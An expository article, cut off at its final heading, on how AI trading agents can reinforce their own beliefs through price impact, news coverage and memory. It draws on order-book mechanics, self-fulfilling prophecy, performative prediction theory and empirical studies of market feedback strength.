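# Feedback loops when AI systems trade on beliefs they generated themselves

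## What is the loop between an AI system's beliefs and the market it trades in?

Automation in financial markets is decades old. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sorts its history into three generations: programs that followed fixed rules, then machine-learning models that made predictions, and now systems that can handle a trade all the way from reading the news to placing the order. Many of the newest systems run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read news, answer questions and state forecasts in words or numbers. An LLM that reads a company announcement can produce a sentiment score, a number for how good or bad the text is for the company's shares. Scores like this, along with forecasts and probabilities, are machine-generated beliefs once somebody can trade on them. (The word "belief" implies nothing about what goes on inside the machine.)

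An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Perception takes in prices, news and company filings, and memory holds past episodes. Reasoning uses both to form a view, and execution turns that view into orders. Perception then takes in the results, including price changes that the agent's own orders caused, so the agent's next belief depends partly on its last one.

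### How an order moves a price

*Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, which is a list of standing offers. Each offer, called a limit order, specifies a price and a quantity and stays in the book until someone accepts it or its owner withdraws it. The bid is the highest price any waiting buyer will pay, the ask is the lowest price any waiting seller will take, and the spread is the difference between them. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which is matched at once with the best offers on the other side.

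Gould and colleagues give the example of a small order book with a bid of $1.50 and an ask of $1.53. A buyer who takes three lots (a lot is the smallest amount the market trades) uses up the cheapest sell offers, and the ask moves to $1.54. A buyer who takes five lots moves it to $1.55. In both cases the ask rises only because the cheapest offers are gone, and nobody has learned anything about the asset.

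Some of the waiting offers come from market makers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's page *Market Maker* defines a market maker as a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock continuously at publicly quoted prices. The firm earns the spread but risks trading with someone who knows more than it does. A burst of buying therefore gives it a reason to raise its quotes, whether or not the buyers know anything.

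Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far, and price impact is the change in price that an order causes. Bouchaud's *Price Impact* (2009) sets out the simplest model, in which the price change equals the net amount bought multiplied by a constant that is larger when liquidity is lower. But in real markets, firms that measure their own trades usually find that impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. The impact also fades with time.

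Bouchaud argues that because traders on modern electronic markets are anonymous, nobody can tell an informed trade from an uninformed one, such as an order based on a misread headline, so both should move the price by about the same amount. Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud (2017), in *The short-term price impact of trades is universal*, compared one asset manager's trades with those of the rest of the market and found no significant difference in impact.

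The fundamental value of an asset is what it is worth given the income it will pay, regardless of what others will bid for it. In the laboratory market that *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2012) analyses, the asset pays 3 each period and the interest rate is 5%, so the value is 3 divided by 0.05, or 60. No such simple formula gives the value of a real company. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, leans towards the view of the economist Fischer Black, who called a market efficient if its prices were within a factor of two of value. If Black was even roughly right about how accurate prices are, nobody could catch an error of half a per cent by comparing the price with the value. Many academics think prices stay much closer to value than Black did, because informed traders buy underpriced assets and sell overpriced ones.

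### One headline, once round the loop

Shares in Halden Pumps, an invented company, trade at 100. The headline "Halden to review dividend policy" appears, which could mean a bigger dividend or a smaller one. System A, an AI agent, scores the headline at +0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1, forecasts a price of 102, and buys. In fact, the board will leave the dividend alone, and the fundamental value of the shares has not changed.

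System A's order uses up the cheaper sell offers, and the price rises to 100.50. System B follows prices, not headlines, and treats a half-per-cent rise on heavy buying as confirmation of good news. It raises its forecast and buys a little too, which keeps the price from slipping back. An hour later, a news site runs the story "Halden shares climb on dividend hopes". System A reads the story, and its score for Halden goes from +0.6 to +0.8.

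This completes one loop, from input to belief to order to price change to new input. A's records now hold a favourable headline, price move and news report, but these are one guess about an ambiguous sentence, counted three times. Anybody auditing the records would think A had gathered three pieces of support.

The loop doesn't have to repeat. The price impact of A's purchase may fade before anyone writes about it, or a patient investor who has read the announcement itself may sell at 100.50 and push the price back down. Whether the loop dies out or grows depends on how strong the response is at each step.

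### Four routes back to the maker

An AI system's beliefs feed back to it fastest through prices. *Binary Option Market Manipulation by Influencing Belief Dynamics* (2025) simulates a market of ten traders who cannot communicate, one of whom has outside information and twice the buying power of the others. The other nine still changed their beliefs, because they were guided by the price, which now reflected the first trader's opinion. Any system that uses recent prices as an input can be influenced in the same way, including by price changes that its own trades caused.

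A belief can also return through the people and machines that respond to it, as it did through the news site in the example and through System B. Tóth and colleagues found a fast version of this in real trading data. Just after a trade, other participants copy it, which increases its impact, but their order flow soon reverses and helps the impact decay. This suggests that on very short time scales other traders do much to correct the feedback they helped create, though a published story can still be read long after the order flow has reversed.

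The third route is slower and goes through the real economy. A company that wants to raise 10 million by selling new shares must sell 100,000 at a price of 100, but 125,000 at a price of 80. The lower price raises its cost of capital, so it may drop a project that would have been profitable. Here the belief changes the company's fundamental value, a possibility central to what the investor George Soros calls reflexivity.

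Evidence that prices affect companies in this way is hard to get, because prices also fall in anticipation of real trouble. In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang avoided this problem by studying price changes caused by investors withdrawing money from mutual funds. They found that a fall in a firm's valuation across the middle half of the range raised the likelihood of a takeover by seven percentage points, against a usual probability of 6%. Bidders usually pay more than the market price, so a pessimistic belief that lowers a firm's share price can lead to a takeover bid that raises it.

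Last, a belief can return through what a system has stored or learned. News stories about price moves become training text for later models, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated training on self-generated data made models less faithful to the original data distribution. The paper itself studies memory. Many agents distil past episodes into rules for later use. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the agent records what it did, and it may derive the same rule again when it next reviews its records. Deleting the rule doesn't help much if the records it influenced remain. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites a summary of what it knows and errors in the old summary carry over into the new one.

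System A might record the lesson that dividend reviews at Halden are good news because the price rose last time. The price did rise, but the record omits who was buying.

We can only guess how serious this is for trading. Wang and colleagues tested household, shopping and science tasks, and their direct evidence is an association between earlier and later rules. The effect of storing rules also varied by model. With Llama-4-Scout, agents that stored only raw records completed 41.6% of new household tasks, compared with 33.3% for agents that also stored rules. With Gemma-4-31B-it, agents that stored both did slightly better on two of the three benchmarks.

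### Three things that look like the loop

Ordinary trading on good information also moves prices, as it should. If the headline had meant a bigger dividend and Halden really had been worth 102, A's purchase would have moved the price towards the right level. Each rise would then have been a reason to buy less, because the shares were less underpriced, whereas in the loop each rise becomes a reason to buy more. LLM traders can be good at ordinary trading. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which the price stayed closer to fundamental value as LLM traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But those LLM traders could see the gap between price and value, which they can't do when all they have is an ambiguous headline.

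Herding means following what others do in preference to one's own information. System B comes close to this. System A doesn't, because it has followed nobody, and the market activity it later reads about is largely the result of its own trades. A loop can therefore occur without herding, with only a single large trader and a news feed. In practice the two will often occur together, since traders who follow the system amplify the market reaction it reads about.

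Deliberate manipulation can leave nearly the same record of orders and stories. In a pump-and-dump scheme, somebody buys shares, talks them up and sells to the people who believed the talk. Xia and colleagues list this among the practices that market rules prohibit. The manipulator knows the price is wrong and plans to sell before it falls. System A has no such plan, so it still holds its shares when the dividend review comes to nothing, and it loses money along with everyone who followed it. An investigator with only the order records might struggle to tell the two cases apart.

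### When a machine takes its own effect for evidence

If A misreads a headline and overvalues Halden by 2, the error stays at 2 however often A trades, because trading doesn't change the headline. But A's trades do move the price, so a system that learns from prices can make its own error larger by trading on it.

*Expectations and Learning from Prices* (Bastianello and Fontanier, 2024) makes this distinction precise for human traders. Its example is a trader who sees Apple's share price rise, doesn't know why, and infers that better-informed people have had good news. The inference is reasonable, but the trader forgets that many other buyers are making it too, so part of the rise comes from people like themselves. In *Partial Equilibrium Thinking, Extrapolation, and Bubbles* (Bastianello and Fontanier, 2025), the first rise makes these traders buy, and their buying causes a second rise.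 A fully rational trader would recognise the second rise as the delayed response of uninformed traders and ignore it, but these traders mistake it for more good news and buy again.

In the extreme case of their 2024 model, the feedback can enlarge an error without limit, even if each trader's bias is fixed and the original news was modest. The same bias does little harm when informed traders strongly influence prices, but it becomes dangerous when most of the buying comes from people who are inferring information from the price. The result applies to machines only to the extent that they make the same inference. System B necessarily makes it, because prices are its only input.

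*How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo, 2008) reduces the problem to simple arithmetic. A first trader's purchase raises the price. A second trader overestimates what the first one knew and buys until the total rise is *a* times as large, then sees that bigger rise and does the same again. If the price starts at 100, the first rise is 0.50 and *a* is 1.2, the price goes to 100.50, then 100.60, 100.72 and about 100.86, rising faster each time. Any *a* above 1 makes the process unstable. To avoid this, the second trader would have to know how much information the first purchase contained, which can't be learned from the price.

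A sharp price move is also poor evidence of news, so a system that infers news from such moves will usually be wrong. Bouchaud counted one-minute price changes more than four times their recent average size and found seven or eight per stock per day, against about one news item per stock every three days. Even if every news item had caused a jump, more than nine in ten jumps would have had no company news behind them. Market-wide and sector-wide moves explained only a few of the rest.

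A version of the mistake can occur without a market. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) studies sequence models, such as LLMs, which predict the next item from the items before it. Suppose such a model picks one of several boxes at random and then treats its own pick as an observation. If the people it learned from tended to know where the prize was, the model will infer that the prize is probably in the box it picked. The paper calls this self-delusion. Its remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, which carry no information about what was true beforehand, and to learn only from their effects.

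In a market, even that is not quite enough, because a purchase raises the price, and the rise is evidence about liquidity more than about Halden. The agent has to subtract its own effect on the price before it interprets the rest of the change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes two kinds of simulated market, one in which the agent's actions don't affect prices, and one in which the agent trades against five opponents and its orders move the price. Only the second gives an agent a chance to learn this subtraction, which is easy only for the first step. System A can estimate from its order log that its own orders account for the 0.50, but it has no record of why System B bought or where the news site got its story.

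## When does a market belief make itself true, and when does it defeat itself?

A belief can bring about the thing it describes. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrates this with an invented bank in 1932, the Last National Bank. The bank is sound and holds plenty of ready money, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Some of them queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and after two days the bank is insolvent.

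The sociologist Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. If a rumour causes the failure of a bank that would otherwise have lasted for years, whoever started the rumour can point to the failure as proof. In a footnote, Merton names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that keeps it from coming true. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives a modern example in which a navigation system shows drivers the fastest road home after a concert, and so many take it that the road jams.

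The bank run is positive feedback, in which a belief pushes the outcome towards itself. The traffic jam is negative feedback, in which acting on the forecast pushes the outcome away from it. A share price can show either, but unlike in the bank run, a belief about the price can come true while a related belief about the dividend does not. System A's buying raised Halden's share price, as the belief "these shares will go up" predicted, but did nothing to raise the dividend. A trader who sells in time can profit even if only the belief about the price comes true.

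### Can a published forecast still be right?

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) argues that a forecaster can usually publish a correct forecast even if forecasts change outcomes. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out the reasoning. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the price that results, the forecaster needs a value of P for which R(P) = P.

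In an invented example, farmers expect wheat to sell for 80, and they plant so little that it would sell for 110. If an economist publishes a forecast of 110, they plant more and the price is 95. If the economist publishes 95 instead, they plant less than they would with a forecast of 110, and the price is 102.50. Each extra 1 in the forecast lowers the price by 0.50, so a forecast of 100 produces a price of 100.

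Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one forecast equals the price it produces whenever R, the function from forecast to resulting price, is continuous and bounded. With one price, a graph shows why. The forecast is on one axis and the resulting price is on the other, both running from 0 to 200, and a diagonal line marks where they are equal. The curve of resulting prices can't start below the diagonal or finish above it, so if it has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Herbert Simon used the same theorem in the same year to argue that a pollster could publish a correct election forecast even if the forecast changed votes.

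The outcome sometimes jumps when the forecast changes slightly, and then there may be no correct forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. A market has a similar jump if many programs sell once a forecast crosses the same threshold. Even without jumps, a correct forecast may not exist. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that a statistically correct public prediction can fail to exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

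Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster can't find it without knowing all of R, including how many people will believe the forecast. If only half of the farmers believe the economist and the rest still expect 80, the correct forecast for wheat is 104, not 100. Palacio-Vera points out that a public forecaster may never learn enough to find it.

Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself also depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. When nearly everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a published forecast can be correct even though the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome in private, because the announcement determines what people do. With enough hermits, the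 forecaster has to understand the situation to get the forecast right. Stock markets contain both. System B is close to a tracker, and an investor who sells when the crowd is buying is close to a hermit, so the same forecast could fulfil itself one week and defeat itself the next, depending on the mix.

### A formula that traders adopted

Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, looked for this effect in the history of option trading. An option is the right to buy or sell an asset later at a price fixed now. The Black-Scholes formula, published in 1973, calculates what an option should cost from the asset's current price, how much that price varies, and a few other numbers. Traders in Chicago began using it, some carrying printed sheets of its values onto the trading floor, and option prices moved closer to those values.

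MacKenzie calls it Barnesian performativity when using a piece of economics makes the economy more like its description. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, treats the term as a new name for Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. But Merton's prophecy has to be false at first, while an option formula might have been roughly right from the start.

The main objection to MacKenzie's account is that the formula may have given sensible values, which competition would have driven prices towards anyway. Trading also became cheaper over the same years, which made the formula's assumptions more realistic. But after the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices moved away from the basic formula and did not go back. That would be odd if the formula had simply described the correct price. It also means that a very widely used model can stop shaping prices quite suddenly.

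### Soros's reflexivity and a test on language models

George Soros built a theory of booms and busts on the same two-way influence. As *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) summarizes it, people in a market try to understand it and also act on their beliefs, and their actions change what they were trying to understand. When a high share price lets a company raise capital more cheaply, its business improves, which seems to justify the price. Soros calls the shared misjudgement behind such a rise the prevailing bias. The bias can grow for years, until the gap between belief and reality becomes too large to sustain and the process runs in reverse, usually faster.

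Critics complain that the theory is too vague to test. If prices keep rising, the bias is still growing, and if they fall, it has begun to unwind, so no price chart could count against it. Soros replies that events with thinking participants can't be tested the way physics is, because what the participants believe helps decide what happens. He offers reflexivity as a way to interpret markets, not to make firm predictions. But the wheat farmers respond to forecasts too, and an economist could still estimate how strongly they respond and be proved wrong. Soros's theory can't be tested this way because it doesn't put a number on the strength of the response.

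Park tested the narrower question of whether knowledge of the theory improves an LLM's forecasts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted whether the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would rise or fall over the next month. The test covered two 72-month periods, the dot-com boom and bust (1996–2001) and the years around the global financial crisis (2004–2009). Park removed the dates, rescaled the prices and called the index an "equity market index" so that the models could not rely on memorized outcomes.

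The prompt had four versions. The shortest contained only prices, the next added company earnings, the third explained reflexivity, and the fourth also explained how it works at each stage of a boom and bust. Each prompt covered either the previous 36 or 60 months. The table gives the share of months in which each model got the direction right, with both episodes combined.

| Model | Months of history | Prices only | Full theory |
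|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 56.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 54.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 54.9% | 56.9% |

Park concludes that the theory helps some models and not others, and that this variation is informative rather than noise. The differences are too small to support that conclusion. The largest gain, for GPT-5 with 60 months of history, was nine more correct months out of 144, and chance typically moves an accuracy measured on 144 months by about four percentage points. Even the shortest prompt described Soros's stages of boom and bust, so every model was given some of the theory.

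When Claude was told about reflexivity, it recognised that shares were overvalued during the dot-com boom but turned pessimistic too early. This pattern makes sense, because human investors who know that a price is too high also struggle with timing. None of these forecasts could affect the market, since the prices were decades old. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can recognise a loop that others created, which is easier than recognising one that it is part of.

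### How far a small push can grow

The feedback strength, b, is how far the price moves when the average forecast moves by one unit. Suppose the price equals a base amount plus b times the average forecast, and the base amount rises permanently by 1. Traders see the price rise by 1 and raise their forecasts by 1, which adds b to the price. They then raise their forecasts by b, which adds b², and so on. The total price increase is 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1−b) as long as b is below 1.

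With b = 0.5, the price rises to 1 above its starting level, then 1.5, then 1.75, and ends 2 above it. Half of that rise comes from traders responding to price moves they caused themselves. With b = 0.9, the final rise is 10, but it takes much longer: after ten terms of the sum, the price is only about 6.5 above its starting level. If System A's misreading of the Halden headline adds a lasting 0.50 to the demand side of the price, the shares end up overpriced by 1 when b = 0.5 and by 5 when b = 0.9.

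Small errors in b matter a lot when b is near 1. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.55 lifts the multiplier from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the multiplier from 10 to 20. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. If a push lasts only one round and b is below 1, its effect is instead multiplied by b each round and fades, quickly at 0.5 and slowly at 0.9.

For the wheat farmers, b is −0.5. A push of 1 ends up moving the price by only 0.67, and the price swings above and below that level before settling. If b were −1 and farmers always expected last year's price, the price would alternate between the same two values forever. If b were below −1, the swings would grow. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists in both cases, but farmers who learn only from last year's price never reach it.

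### A market small enough to solve

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, use a laboratory market for which anyone can work out b exactly. It follows an experiment from 2008 by the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues. The asset is the one valued at 60 earlier, with an average dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%. Six participants forecast its price, and a computer sets the price by one equation:

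price today = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + 3) / 1.05

The numerator is the resale price plus the dividend that a buyer expects to have tomorrow. Dividing it by 1.05 gives the sum that would grow to the same amount in the bank. If the price stays constant, today's price and the expected resale price are the same number, p. Then 1.05p = p + 3, so 0.05p = 3 and p = 60, which is the fundamental value.

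Subtracting 60 from both sides shows that today's price differs from 60 by the average forecast's distance from 60, divided by 1.05. Feedback strength is therefore 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and the multiplier is 21. This is strong positive feedback, only just below the threshold of 1. The small pull back towards 60 comes from the dividend, which stays at 3 however high the price goes, so an expensive asset is a poor deal compared with the bank.

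Suppose everyone forecasts that tomorrow's price will equal the latest price they know, which is yesterday's. The price's distance from 60 then shrinks by a factor of 1.05 each period, or a little under 5%. An error of 20 becomes 19.0, then 18.1, and takes about 14 periods to halve. The price does return to 60, but someone watching for only a few periods might think it had settled at 78.

Now suppose they extrapolate, and add g times the last price change to the last price. If x is the distance from 60, the equation becomes

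x(t) = [(1 + g) · x(t−1) − g · x(t−2)] / 1.05

If x is multiplied by the same factor λ every period, then λ must satisfy 1.05λ² − (1 + g)λ + g = 0. The product of the two solutions is g/1.05. If g is above the threshold of 1.05, this product is above 1, so at least one solution is larger than 1 in size and deviations grow. If g is between 0 and 1.05, both solutions are smaller than 1 in size and deviations die away.

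The next table starts from a price of 60 followed by a price of 62, with nothing wrong except that one rise of 2.

| Periods after the price reached 62 | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 61.8 | 63.1 | 67.1 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 76.9 |
| 11 | 61.2 | 61.5 | 91.1 |

Mild extrapolation enlarges the bump, which then fades. With g = 1.3, however, the price climbs to 91, where the rises have become too small for the forecasts to support it. The same rule then drives the price down past 60, and the next swing is so large that the equation alone would give a negative price. Forecasters can cause these swings just by expecting each price move to be followed by a slightly larger one in the same direction.

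This calculation assumes that forecasters don't track how well their rules perform, but real forecasters change their rules when they lose. Bubbles still form in some of the markets that researchers have run with this equation, both among people and among LLMs.

### A forecast of a rise and a forecast of a level

Suppose the price in this market is 60 and all six participants come to believe it will be 80 tomorrow, a rise of 20. The equation sets today's price at (80 + 3)/1.05, which is 79.05, so nearly all of the rise happens today. If they go on forecasting 80, tomorrow's price is also 79.05, and anyone who buys today hoping to gain 20 gains only the dividend.

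A forecast that a price will rise can defeat itself. Traders who expect a higher price tomorrow buy today, and their buying brings the rise forward. The more people believe the forecast and the faster they trade on it, the less the price rises tomorrow. This is Merton's suicidal prophecy, and it is one reason a profitable signal tends to stop working once many traders use it.

The forecast of a level was much more accurate. Participants predicted 80 and the price was 79.05, an error of just over 1%, even though the asset is worth 60. Each forecast earns up to 1,300 points, minus a penalty based on the squared error, so they would earn about 1,276. A forecaster who had correctly calculated the value and predicted 60 would have earned nothing, because any error above 7 earns zero.

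Some forecasts in this market can be wrong about value yet predict the price exactly for as long as people hold them. If everyone expects the price's distance from 60 to grow by exactly 5% a period, it will. A price of 70 rises to 70.50 and then to about 71.03, as everyone forecast. Economists call this a rational bubble. Buyers accept the high price because its growth makes up for the poor dividend. The bubble must eventually end in the experiment because the computer rejects forecasts above 1,000. Participants who know about that limit can reason backwards to a price of 60.

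Many trading systems forecast returns (the percentage change in price), while others estimate what an asset is worth. Fast trading on a shared return forecast tends to remove the predicted return, which makes the forecast wrong. A shared estimate of worth can persist, because trading on it moves the price toward the estimate, and the price then seems to confirm it.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

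Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem. A model's accuracy often decays after it goes into use, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when the model's own predictions change that data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and they give stock prices as an example.

In this set-up, a model has settings θ, and a rule, D(θ), gives the data that appear once the model is in use. Repeated retraining is a cycle of fitting a model, using it, and collecting the new data for the next fit. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produced gives back the same model. In the example where the outcome is always on the opposite side of one half from the forecast, no model is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

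Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The value γ is the least curvature of the loss (the penalty for errors) around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the distance, and if it is 0.9, they may remove only 65%.

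For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. If the average outcome moves in proportion to the forecast, ε is the size of b, and the theorem gives the rule that feedback strength must lie between −1 and 1. The theorem also covers models with thousands of settings. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions doesn't hold.

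A stable model can still be a worse predictor than another model. One of their examples is a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6 plus 0.3 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. Retraining settles on a forecast of 0.643, and the coin then comes up heads 64.3% of the time. But a forecast of 0.75 has a smaller average squared error (0.225 against 0.230), although heads then come up only 67.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast has the smaller error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

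By the usual measure of accuracy, the best model here exaggerates its forecasts and profits from pushing the outcome, so it is unclear how to score such forecasters. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and best models are close together when the data shift only a little and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can be far apart in other cases. The best model is also harder to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that retraining once is enough to check stability, whereas checking that a model is the best requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative.

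Real markets break a basic assumption of this framework, that the world always responds to the same model in the same way, regardless of which models were used before. Traders remember, so a trading model that worked in January may face competitors in June who have learned to trade against it.

### A market maker that believes in a trend

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, include competitors like that in a model of prices. The model has a reference valuation, which is the asset's value according to the prevailing trading strategy. The price drifts towards that valuation at a rate of ε times the gap between them, plus random noise. (This ε sets the speed of the drift and differs from the ε in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem.) The valuation matters only because many traders use it, and it need not have anything to do with fundamental value.

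Suppose a market maker sees a price of 100 and believes it will drift up by 0.50 by the end of the day. It centres its quotes on 100.50, and the price starts moving towards that level. If ε is 1, with time measured in days, the price will end at 100.25 on average, and a competitor who knows this can profit by selling to the market maker. If ε is 4, the price will end at 101 on average, and the competitor can profit by buying early and selling later. If ε is 2, the morning forecast is right on average, but halfway through the day the market maker expects a further rise of 0.25, while the average rise over the rest of the day is only 0.125.

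Kleitsikas and colleagues prove that the only stable valuation in this version of the model is the current price, because competitors can detect and exploit any other. No belief in a trend can therefore last. As before, a forecast of a rise defeats itself, but this version models the competitors explicitly.

Kleitsikas and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the set-up. When market makers also worry about holding too much stock, they adjust their quotes to get rid of it, and a stable strategy exists that differs from the current price. Feedback then remains in the market without anyone holding a mistaken belief. In simulations of this version, a strategy that allowed for the feedback earned more than a standard one once ε was above about 4. That shows how much a trader could gain if prices followed the equation. The researchers did not estimate ε from market data, so the simulations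 provide little evidence of how strong the pull is in any actual market.

### Putting numbers on real markets

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to supply the missing measurements. Their formula for feedback strength is

r = (AI share × signal correlation × feedback) / price impact

They put the AI share, which is the fraction of institutional investors that use AI, at 0.70. Signal correlation, which measures how far the errors of different AI systems coincide, is put at 0.60. Feedback, the fraction of a gap between price and value that passes into the value by the next period, is put at 0.28. The multiplier is 1/(1−r), as before. They conclude that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and that AI therefore makes losses in extreme events 18 to 54% larger.

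None of the three inputs comes from observing AI systems trade. Meng and Chen estimated correlation by comparing the returns of pairs of institutions. They found that returns differed 36% less within pairs of AI users than within other pairs, then inferred the correlation by assuming how noisy each investor's information is. They estimated feedback from how long gaps between prices and a value derived from analysts' forecasts tend to last. Gaps can last because prices change the real business, but also because investors learn slowly or because the same shock hits many firms. Meng and Chen acknowledge this and call the feedback estimate their least directly identified number.

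The AI share has the weakest basis. It comes from trends in Form 13F filings, the quarterly reports in which large US investment managers list their shareholdings for the Securities and Exchange Commission. A filing can show that a fund held Apple shares on the last day of the quarter, but not whether a person, a simple rule or a neural network chose them. Meng and Chen did find that portfolios became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical holdings, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years up to 2022. Index funds and the growth of a few giant technology companies could also have caused this rise. Meng and Chen ran checks on both, but they accept that they can't rule out every other explanation.

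They also counted company filings that mention "artificial intelligence", which rose from 196 in 2013 to 7,648 in 2020. This count measures how much firms talk about AI, and a fund can mention AI without changing how it trades or use it to trade every day without mentioning it.

One of their tests does bear on the mechanism. If AI systems share the same errors all the time, returns should vary about as much among AI users in a crisis as in calm periods. In stressed quarters, the spread of returns was 1.08 times its calm-period size among AI users, a change that chance could easily explain, and 1.41 times among other investors. This fits their account, but the data include so few crisis quarters that a real change among AI users might not have shown up.

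Even if all three inputs were exact, they would not give the published range of 18–54%. Multiplying 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28 gives a feedback strength of 0.118, which makes losses about 13% larger. Reaching the published range requires a price impact between about 0.78 and 0.34. Those values come from the model's assumed form, in which price impact falls as AI spreads, not from measured trades. Price impact is also a price change per share traded, while the other three inputs have no units, so the result depends on the unit used to count shares unless somebody fixes a scale.

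The direction of the effect is also doubtful. When price impact is low, an order moves the price less, which should weaken the loop from belief to price, but the formula divides by price impact, so a lower value strengthens the loop. Meng and Chen describe the fall in price impact as a loss of market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a fall means a deeper market. One could defend the formula by arguing that traders place larger orders when each order moves the price less. In the simplest models of that kind, however, the larger orders and the smaller impact cancel out, so AI's spread would have no effect through this channel.

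The 18–54% range is therefore best read as the result of one set of assumptions. The point that correlated errors and feedback multiply each other doesn't depend on those figures. Measuring the feedback itself would require a case in which AI forecasts changed for a reason unrelated to the market. Meng and Chen suggest studying outages at companies that supply AI models. If many funds lost the same model for a day and the gaps between price and value closed faster than usual, that would be evidence about b that quarterly filings can't provide.

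## How do machines turn news into forecasts and forecasts into orders?

The oldest method is to count words. Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007) applied it to the 1984 to 1999 editions of "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column on the previous day's trading. A program counted the words in each column that fell into each of 77 categories from a psychology dictionary, such as weakness or failure. A statistical procedure then combined the 77 counts into one number that captured as much of their variation as possible. That number mostly tracked negative words, so Tetlock called it pessimism.

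When pessimism was one standard deviation higher, the Dow Jones index of large US companies returned 8.1 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) less the next day. The index regained 6.8 of those basis points over the following four days. Genuine bad news about companies' value would have lowered prices permanently, so the recovery suggests that the column, or the mood it captured, pushed prices away from value for a few days.

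Tetlock also measured the reverse effect, of the market on the column. After a 1% fall in the Dow, pessimism in the next column rose by 5.8% of a standard deviation. If both estimates are causal, that added pessimism takes another half a basis point off the index. The feedback strength is therefore about 0.005, far too weak to keep a slide going. But this estimate covers only one column, which people read in the morning.

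Word counts also ignore grammar. "No, the economy is not strong" can get the same score as a sentence that denies it.

### Commercial news analytics

News analytics firms sell scores that a trading program can use directly. RavenPack, for example, scores each story's relevance to each company, from 0 for a passing mention to 100 for a story mainly about that company. It also provides a sentiment score and the number of days since a similar event was in the news.

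Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, used these fields to choose headlines. They kept only stories with a relevance score of 100 and no similar event in the past 90 days, and dropped headlines that merely reported a share price going up or down. That last filter would have removed "Halden shares climb on dividend hopes" before System A could read it, but not an article on Halden's prospects by a journalist who was optimistic because the shares had risen.

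The scores can also be wrong about who benefits. In December 2023 the US health insurer Cigna gave up its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and announced a large share buyback. The vendor's sentiment score for Humana was a favourable 0.65, although Humana's shareholders had just lost the prospect of a takeover premium. GPT-4 called the headline bad for Humana. (Articles that software misreads also provide a natural experiment on whether the scores themselves move prices.)

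### Asking a language model whether the news is good

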